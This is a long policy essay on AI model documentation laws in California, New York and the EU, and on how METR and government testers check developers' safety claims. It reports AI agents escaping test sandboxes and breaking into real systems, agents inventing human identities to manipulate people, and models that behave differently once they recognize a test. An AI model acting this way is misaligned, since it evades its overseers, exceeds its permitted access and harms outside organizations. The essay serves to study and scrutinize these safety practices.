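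A covered developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the day it makes the model available to outsiders. The report includes the following items, none of which is a test result: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

Developers that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers." They must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their own safety framework. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage,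 in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

Suppose the invented company Marlow trained Heron 2.1 with enough computing power for SB 53 to apply. If Marlow had $300 million in revenue, its report could fit on half a page. If it had $600 million, it would also have to include the summaries, but one of them could truthfully state that no outside evaluators took part. SB 53 doesn't set a length for the summaries, and Marlow wouldn't have to give the number of test questions or the uncertainty in its scores.

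Developers can put all this in a system card or model card, which then counts as the report. Recent cards from Anthropic and OpenAI go far beyond these requirements.

A large developer must also publish its safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including risk thresholds, protection of the model's parameters and the use of models inside the company. Another topic is how the developer incorporates national and international standards, which could give NIST's voluntary documentation template some indirect legal weight. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

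Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can't request these documents under the state's public records law, but the office will publish anonymized information about incidents every year starting in 2027.

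Developers may black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. NIST's draft has no such rule. A developer that only has to publish a summary can leave out a detail without having to explain the omission.

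Under SB 53, the state Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. This penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that never published its report would face no fine.

The law also gives developers some discretion over when to publish a new report. They must publish one for a new model or a "substantially modified" version, and large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. After SB 53 took effect, OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that didn't cover GPT-5.4 Pro. If Pro was the same model with more computation per answer, OpenAI could argue that Pro didn't need its own report.

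Since January 1, 2026, a California law separate from SB 53 has required developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training datasets, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) explains. The summaries must cover 12 categories of information, and the requirement applies to systems released since January 2022. SB 53 itself doesn't require any information about training data.

xAI sued to overturn that law three days before it took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". That is a reasonable objection to publishing the datasets themselves or a precise recipe for combining them. It is weaker against a high-level summary, which a competitor could hardly use to copy the model.

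### What New York adds

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from California's law than it does now. The governor signed the act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027.

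The amended act, published by the New York State Senate as Senate Bill 8828, copies California's thresholds, transparency report, redaction rules and provision on system cards almost word for word. A developer can therefore use one card for both states, although some differences between the laws matter.

California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten topics in its safety framework, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York also gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and they need the state's agreement to set their own schedule for reporting on internal use. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their owners and contacts, and can be fined $1,000 for each day it is missing.

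The act caps penalties for other violations at $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes fines "starting at" $1 million. As in California, these penalties apply only to large developers.

The most important difference may be that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, including reporting and publication requirements. California's agency has no such general power. New York could, for example, specify what a risk assessment summary must contain without waiting for the legislature.

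Illinois has also enacted a frontier law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Unlike the other two states' laws, it requires large developers to use third-party evaluators.

### What the EU requires, and who may read it

The EU AI Act covers far more models than California's law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules up to June 2026, puts the Act's threshold for basic duties at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of California's. The strictest duties start at 10²⁵, a tenth of California's, and the European AI Office can extend them to smaller models that it considers a systemic risk.

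CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The count of three is probably too low, because many developers don't publish how much computing power they use and SB 53 doesn't require them to. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether the law covers a particular model.

CSIS lists technical documentation and a copyright policy as the basic duties for general-purpose models. Article 53 of the act divides the documentation among different readers:

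- **Regulators** can request technical documentation about the model's design, training, testing and energy use.
- **Companies that build on the model** receive enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties.
- **The public** gets a summary of the content used for training.

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation for regulators and customers unless the model poses a systemic risk. They still have to publish the summary.

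The European Commission's template for that summary requires developers to list the main public datasets and the types of other sources they used. They must also list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content collected from each, though the requirement is lower for small companies. A publisher could check such a list for its own website, but it can't do that with Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, which describes training data in a single paragraph.

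The act is vague about how to fulfill some of these duties, so the EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the act, and others have to show this another way. In 2025, Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The code includes a Model Documentation Form, which marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Information about the computing power and energy used in training, for example, is for regulators. The code encourages developers to consider publishing the information but doesn't require them to publish it. A hospital that only uses a finished chatbot has no right to see the form.

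For models that pose a systemic risk, signatories also send the AI Office their safety framework and a Safety and Security Model Report. In the report, they explain why they consider the risks acceptable and what would change that conclusion. They also describe their tests and safeguards and include random samples of test inputs and outputs. These samples let regulators see the kind of example that Reed and colleagues did not find in three published reports from 2025.

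This report is due when the model goes on the market, though a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. Signatories publish a summary only if doing so is needed to assess or reduce the risk. People in the EU may therefore learn more from a system card that satisfies California law than from what the EU's safety rules require developers to publish.

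The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Marlow had €600 million in revenue, its maximum fine would be €18 million. For a company the size of Google, the maximum would be billions, compared with $1 million in California.

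### The first disputes in California

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High rating for cybersecurity. A group called the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misaligned behavior at this rating, and that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

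OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the model's safety report. But it said it had no definitive test for that kind of independence and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment.

The Midas Project had a good point about the timing, since a company that finds its framework unclear should clarify it before a release depends on what it means. But an unclear rule also makes a violation harder to prove. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

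KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had no duty to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because SB 53 covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The exception for testing applies only to tests designed to provoke such deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. It is debatable whether the models' escape involved deception. Any report would have gone confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, so the public would not have learned of the attack from it.

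OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily, and in August it asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation" for behavior that could break through another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protections against models bypassing a developer's security controls. The quoted passages don't mention public disclosure.

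The request was a change of position for OpenAI. It had opposed California's first frontier bill in 2024 and didn't support SB 53 until the governor had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who warned that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but added that the protections might be necessary anyway.

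The concern about competition is stronger for monitoring during training than for the documents SB 53 already requires, because monitoring takes engineers and computing power, whereas a company with over $500 million in revenue can afford to write a few summaries.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, mainly under older laws. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports claims of unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and of public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. Even if this is true, OpenAI didn't necessarily violate SB 53 by not disclosing the others, because the law never requires developers to publish individual incidents.

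The state also calls OpenAI's promises about safety deceptive. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The older business law carries a penalty of only $2,500 per violation by each defendant, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation of SB 53. But the older law covers ordinary promises about safety as well as catastrophic risks, and the state is also asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits. A misleading system card could therefore create legal trouble largely unrelated to SB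 53.

### Whether federal law will replace the state laws

The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws with a lighter national one. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" rules. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national law that would replace the state laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

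So far, the state laws have survived. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation but dropped it. Attorneys general from 36 states opposed a later attempt to put such a ban in a defense bill (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. In August 2026, The Next Web described Congress as deadlocked.

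SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and California can let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents.

OpenAI supports state laws as a route to a national standard. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that neither a "patchwork of state laws" nor a federal process without clear rules would add up to a coherent system. For documentation, at least, the state laws are still fairly compatible, since one system card can satisfy both California and New York.

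A national law based on SB 53 would cover more of the country but would not necessarily require better documents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute fits this description, since an outside group raised the concern.

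### A legal minimum or documents written for lawyers

Supporters of mandatory documentation can point to the late cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 in 2025. SB 53 now requires developers of the models it covers to publish a report no later than the model's release. Calling a public release "experimental", as Google did, probably wouldn't exempt a developer, because the law exempts outside access only if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

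Companies can also drop voluntary promises. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute warned that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development as they approached certain red lines. SB 53 doesn't prevent this, but a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

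*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, argues that SB 53 also produces evidence about risks that can inform later laws. This helps lawmakers, who risk writing bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait. Under the law, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims.

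However, "verify" overstates the role of the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 requires the office to review incident reports but doesn't give it the power to inspect models or repeat tests. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs better means of evaluation and must ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. They disclose that one of them now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, and that an adviser has joined OpenAI.

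Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". This is too harsh, because large developers must also summarize the results of their assessments and can be fined for breaking their own frameworks.

But because developers write their own frameworks, those fines give their lawyers a good reason to prefer vague promises. If Marlow promises that two outside laboratories will test each model for at least four weeks, a three-week test is a violation, while a competitor that promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate" can hardly break its promise.

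System cards carry a similar risk, because a specific claim about catastrophic risk is easier to prove false than a general one. Developers have shown little sign of disclosing less so far. More than ten months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI put several unfavorable findings at the front of its GPT-6.2 card, and Anthropic still publishes cards of over 200 pages. The danger currently looks greater for frameworks, where developers make promises, than for cards, where they mostly report completed tests.

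More specific rules would make vague wording less attractive. For example, a state could require every summary to include the number of test questions, the uncertainty in the results and the safeguards active during the test. New York's new office could add such requirements through its rulemaking power. California's SB 53 currently only encourages developers to follow industry best practices in their reports, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices the state still has to make.

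CSIS finds that American and international rules increasingly share the same basic requirements: a published safety framework, risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. They still differ in which models and harms they cover. The EU's code, for instance, includes large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which the American laws leave out. The table compares what each law requires developers to make public.

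| Law | Public | Confidential | Not required |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Basic report at release; for large developers, also the safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Incident reports; large developers' summaries of risks from internal use | Training data, computing power, results by group, outside testing |
| California, training data law | Summaries of training datasets | No regular filings | Safety tests, risk assessments |
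| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Same as SB 53, plus a list of large developers that have filed their statements | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, unless the state adds rules |
| EU, all general-purpose models | Summary of training content | Technical documentation for regulators; information for companies that build on the model | A public model card or public test results |
| EU, models with systemic risk (under the code) | Summaries of the framework and model report, only where needed to assess or reduce risk | Full framework, model report and incident reports for regulators | Publication of the full model report |

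## Who checks that what a card says is true?

A model's developer chooses the tests, runs most of them, interprets the results and writes the card. Outside bodies check parts of this work, but none appears to verify an entire card before publication. METR, the nonprofit whose summaries Anthropic prints in its cards, has published several critical reviews of Anthropic's safety claims. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also test models, sometimes before release, but only some of their findings are public.

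### Numbers, tests and conclusions

Suppose Marlow reports that Heron 2.1 scored 80% on 200 virology questions, and concludes that the model would be of little help to someone building a biological weapon. A checker could confirm the score by rerunning the test or counting the correct answers in the logs. Neither check would show whether the questions measure what Marlow says they do, since a model can answer virology questions well and still be useless in a laboratory. Even a correct score on a good test supports Marlow's conclusion only if the company can explain why 80% is low enough.

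These checks require different kinds of access. A checker needs the model or the logs to confirm the number, and the questions and some expertise in virology to judge the test. Checking the conclusion mainly requires Marlow's full reasoning, so an outsider with only the published card has the best chance of checking that part.

A published number can be wrong even if the company is trying to be honest. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems three times during cybersecurity tests, but they had done so four times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set from other tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a January incident involving an early version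 of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic, not METR, found the mistake, and it did so because it had to hand over its records. This is a good argument for outside checks, even when there are few checkers.

It is harder to check whether a safety test measures the right thing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, because they don't make standardized claims about risk that anybody could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned to do well on such benchmarks. METR has no equivalent of the accounting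 rules that financial auditors use to check a company's books.

METR has mostly checked whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from its evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion, though it could still be true for reasons the report didn't give.

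### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic puts most of its argument about misalignment in its risk reports, so a check of its system cards has to include them. In the August report, Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It then argues that severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere, and that Anthropic has failed to notice, is very unlikely. Finally, it argues that if a model is misaligned only in certain situations, Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards will probably limit the harm.

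Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Its feedback led to small changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions.

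The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They relied on something close to the first claim in Anthropic's chain and put much less weight on the others.

This matters because a conclusion based on models' limited capabilities loses its basis when the models improve, though strong enough safeguards may still work. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Two weeks later, it reported in the Fable 5.1 card that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected.

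Outside testers also have trouble establishing how capable a model is. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated before could solve, and METR concluded that it couldn't use these tasks to set an upper bound. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread nuanced instructions and prioritized poorly. METR wrote that it would need more time, tests and information from Anthropic to make a more confident assessment.

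Jurkovic and colleagues called the August risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If the methods might miss a more dangerous model, a reassuring result from them is only weak evidence of safety.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. The reviewers concluded from these that Anthropic's monitoring, one of its safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples didn't change the overall rating, which depended mainly on the models' capabilities.

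Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a reply to the review. It had already admitted some of the weaknesses, including that capabilities might change suddenly as models get bigger. But listing general limitations doesn't address the criticism that the methods might miss a higher risk.

### What greater access revealed

Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators* on October 15, 2026, five days before the review. It announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It had signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic believes evaluators need expertise and must be independent, which means they can't own shares in the company they assess.

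According to Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can demand redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data and details of its models' architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. These terms are much better than those of the October review, which Anthropic had the right to block.

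METR published two documents on November 5 that give an idea of what an evaluator can learn from more access. For one of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

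*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

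Nobody can measure the speed of a company's research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The public statement accurately described Anthropic's best guess, but it gave a "no" when the result was too close to call. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because Anthropic treats a sustained doubling as a sign of danger, and it later reported no such doubling in the card for Opus 5.5.

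METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic could redact any non-public information from these documents, a broader right than the one it described in October.

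METR helped readers by listing the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were quite uncertain about it. Outsiders can't interpret that evidence for themselves because they can't see it.

The lightweight review had no redactions and the high-access assessment had many, probably because the assessment drew on far more confidential material. An evaluator with more access is therefore more likely to be right but less able to show why, so readers have to rely more on the evaluator's judgment and independence.

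### The objection that METR is too close to Anthropic

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

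Friendly relations evidently haven't stopped METR from publishing unwelcome findings. METR said publicly that Anthropic's February report didn't support its own conclusion, and was equally blunt in October. Nobody outside can tell, though, whether METR softened any of its findings.

Gyges is right about authority. METR can criticize Anthropic but has no power to delay a release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Neither California nor New York requires developers to use outside testers.

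Most of the published criticism concerns Anthropic because Anthropic gave METR the material. A developer that never opens its records to anyone will have fewer embarrassing findings published about it, but that doesn't mean it has a better record. METR also ran a pilot from February 16 to March 16, 2026, that assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

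### Government testers

The US government's main tester is CAISI, the center within NIST. It made its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes testing before and after release and reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models.

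Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. This helps in testing for weapons risks, because the evaluators can use secret knowledge of real threats that a nonprofit would not have.

However, a system card can't include classified results. NIST doesn't say in the announcement how long the tests last, who pays for them or whether anyone will publish the findings. It presents the agreements as a way to inform the government and encourage voluntary improvements to products. The agreements may do both without showing readers whether the figures in a particular card are right. If a developer writes only that CAISI tested its model, readers don't learn what the test found.

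The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a more visible role in published documents. OpenAI names it as an outside tester in the card for GPT-6 Astra. AISI also tested Claude Mythos 5 and published its own report on an incident during the cybersecurity testing. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how agents in the test invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. AISI is government-funded, and its incident report shows that it can publish bad news about a developer's model, and about its own testing, outside the developer's card.

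NIST also runs the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models in a sealed-off environment on data their developers haven't seen. NIST's road map for the program, dated July 24, describes it as still in its initial phase (NIST, 2026). Organizations contribute unpublished datasets, each with a "meaningful" task, and developers submit models (Defense One, 2026). The first evaluations were due to begin in August.

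This setup deals directly with contamination. Every model is also tested on the same data and scored the same way, and developers learn how theirs compares with the others, according to NIST's (2026) announcement of the program. Anyone who accepts the rules can participate.

The subjects are still narrow, though. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists three initial tasks, all image analysis by models that handle pictures and text. NIST's *FAQs* lists the use cases as quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos. None of these would help a reader check a claim about biological weapons, refusals or misalignment. NIST plans to add tasks, but the format suits questions with known answers, and many of the most important judgments in a system card don't have known answers.

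The table compares the government programs with METR's test of Mythos 5.1, for which METR (2026) published unusually clear terms.

| Tester | Who pays | Access | Duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Mythos 5.1 | No payment from Anthropic | The model through a programming interface, with its reasoning visible; a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks | 10 business days | Summary in the system card; Anthropic could edit it, METR approved the final text |
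| CAISI | US government body; the announcement mentions no fees | Models before and after release, often with fewer safeguards | Not stated | Not stated |
| AISI | UK government | Includes cybersecurity tests of leading models | No general period announced | Some results in developers' cards, some on its own site |
| AITE | US government program; developers volunteer | Models run on secret data in a sealed environment | Continuing, with new tasks over time | Developers learn how they compare with others |

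The METR row also shows why "tested by a third party" can be misleading. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic and on background knowledge, and added a few tests of its own. It could judge whether the 212 benchmark scores were consistent with each other and what they implied, but it had time to rerun at most a few of them.

### When a model recognizes the test

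Outside testers and developers both face the problem that a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. If it does, even an honest tester's accurate score won't show how the model behaves in real use.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of tasks when it takes the situation to be real, and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80% of tests, testers will see violations in 1% of all tests. If the next version recognizes 96% but is otherwise identical, they will see violations in 0.2%. The developer could truthfully report an 80% drop in rule-breaking, although nothing has changed for users. With 300 tests, the chance of seeing no violations would rise from about 5% to about 55%.

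Real models don't divide so neatly into two modes, but published results trend in this direction. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra had two months earlier. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Measurements of this awareness probably miss some cases because they depend partly on what a model writes.

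In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and this problem was already the main point of disagreement. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might weaken Anthropic's alignment assessment. Such awareness casts doubt on the conclusion more than on the scores, since a tester could rerun every scenario, get the same scores and still not know how the model behaves outside the tests.

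A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to the open internet, and it entered the systems of real organizations. Testers therefore can't solve the problem just by making models believe that everything is a test.

Records of real use are probably the best available supplement, because nobody staged them. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of Claude for this reason. An outsider with 10 days of access to a model can't see such records, but an embedded team might. This is a stronger argument for embedding evaluators than the comparison with banks. But the value of the records depends on how well monitoring selects the ones people read, and METR had doubts about Anthropic's monitoring.

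### Public relations and inconvenient admissions

Critics sometimes dismiss system cards and risk reports as public relations, and the documents do serve that purpose. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts how Amodei answered a critic of Anthropic in October by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including its extensive reports and cards. A company that cites its cards as proof of good character has an interest in how they look.

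The sentence about the "factor of 2" is an example of the effect such an interest can have. Anthropic left out the part of its own analysis that made the answer uncertain, though it didn't invent a figure. Readers of the public version had no way to notice the omission, which came to light only because METR had read the private version.

But Anthropic discloses some things that a document written purely for public relations would leave out. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, highlights Anthropic's admission that a gap in a classifier went unnoticed for eleven months. As a result, Anthropic raised its earlier estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. The post also notes that Anthropic was less sure of its "low" rating for automated research because models had outgrown its best tests.

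In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses other disclosures by Anthropic, including that agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, and that Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behavior in a production training run. He finds some of this alarming and points out that Anthropic didn't have to reveal it. Outsiders can use such details to ask better questions, and can check in the next report whether Anthropic has fixed the problems.

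An admission that makes a company look bad is usually more believable than a reassurance, because the company gains little by inventing it. But it doesn't prove that the company has disclosed everything. Anthropic can admit only to what it has noticed and decided to publish, and it didn't notice the gap in its classifier for eleven months.
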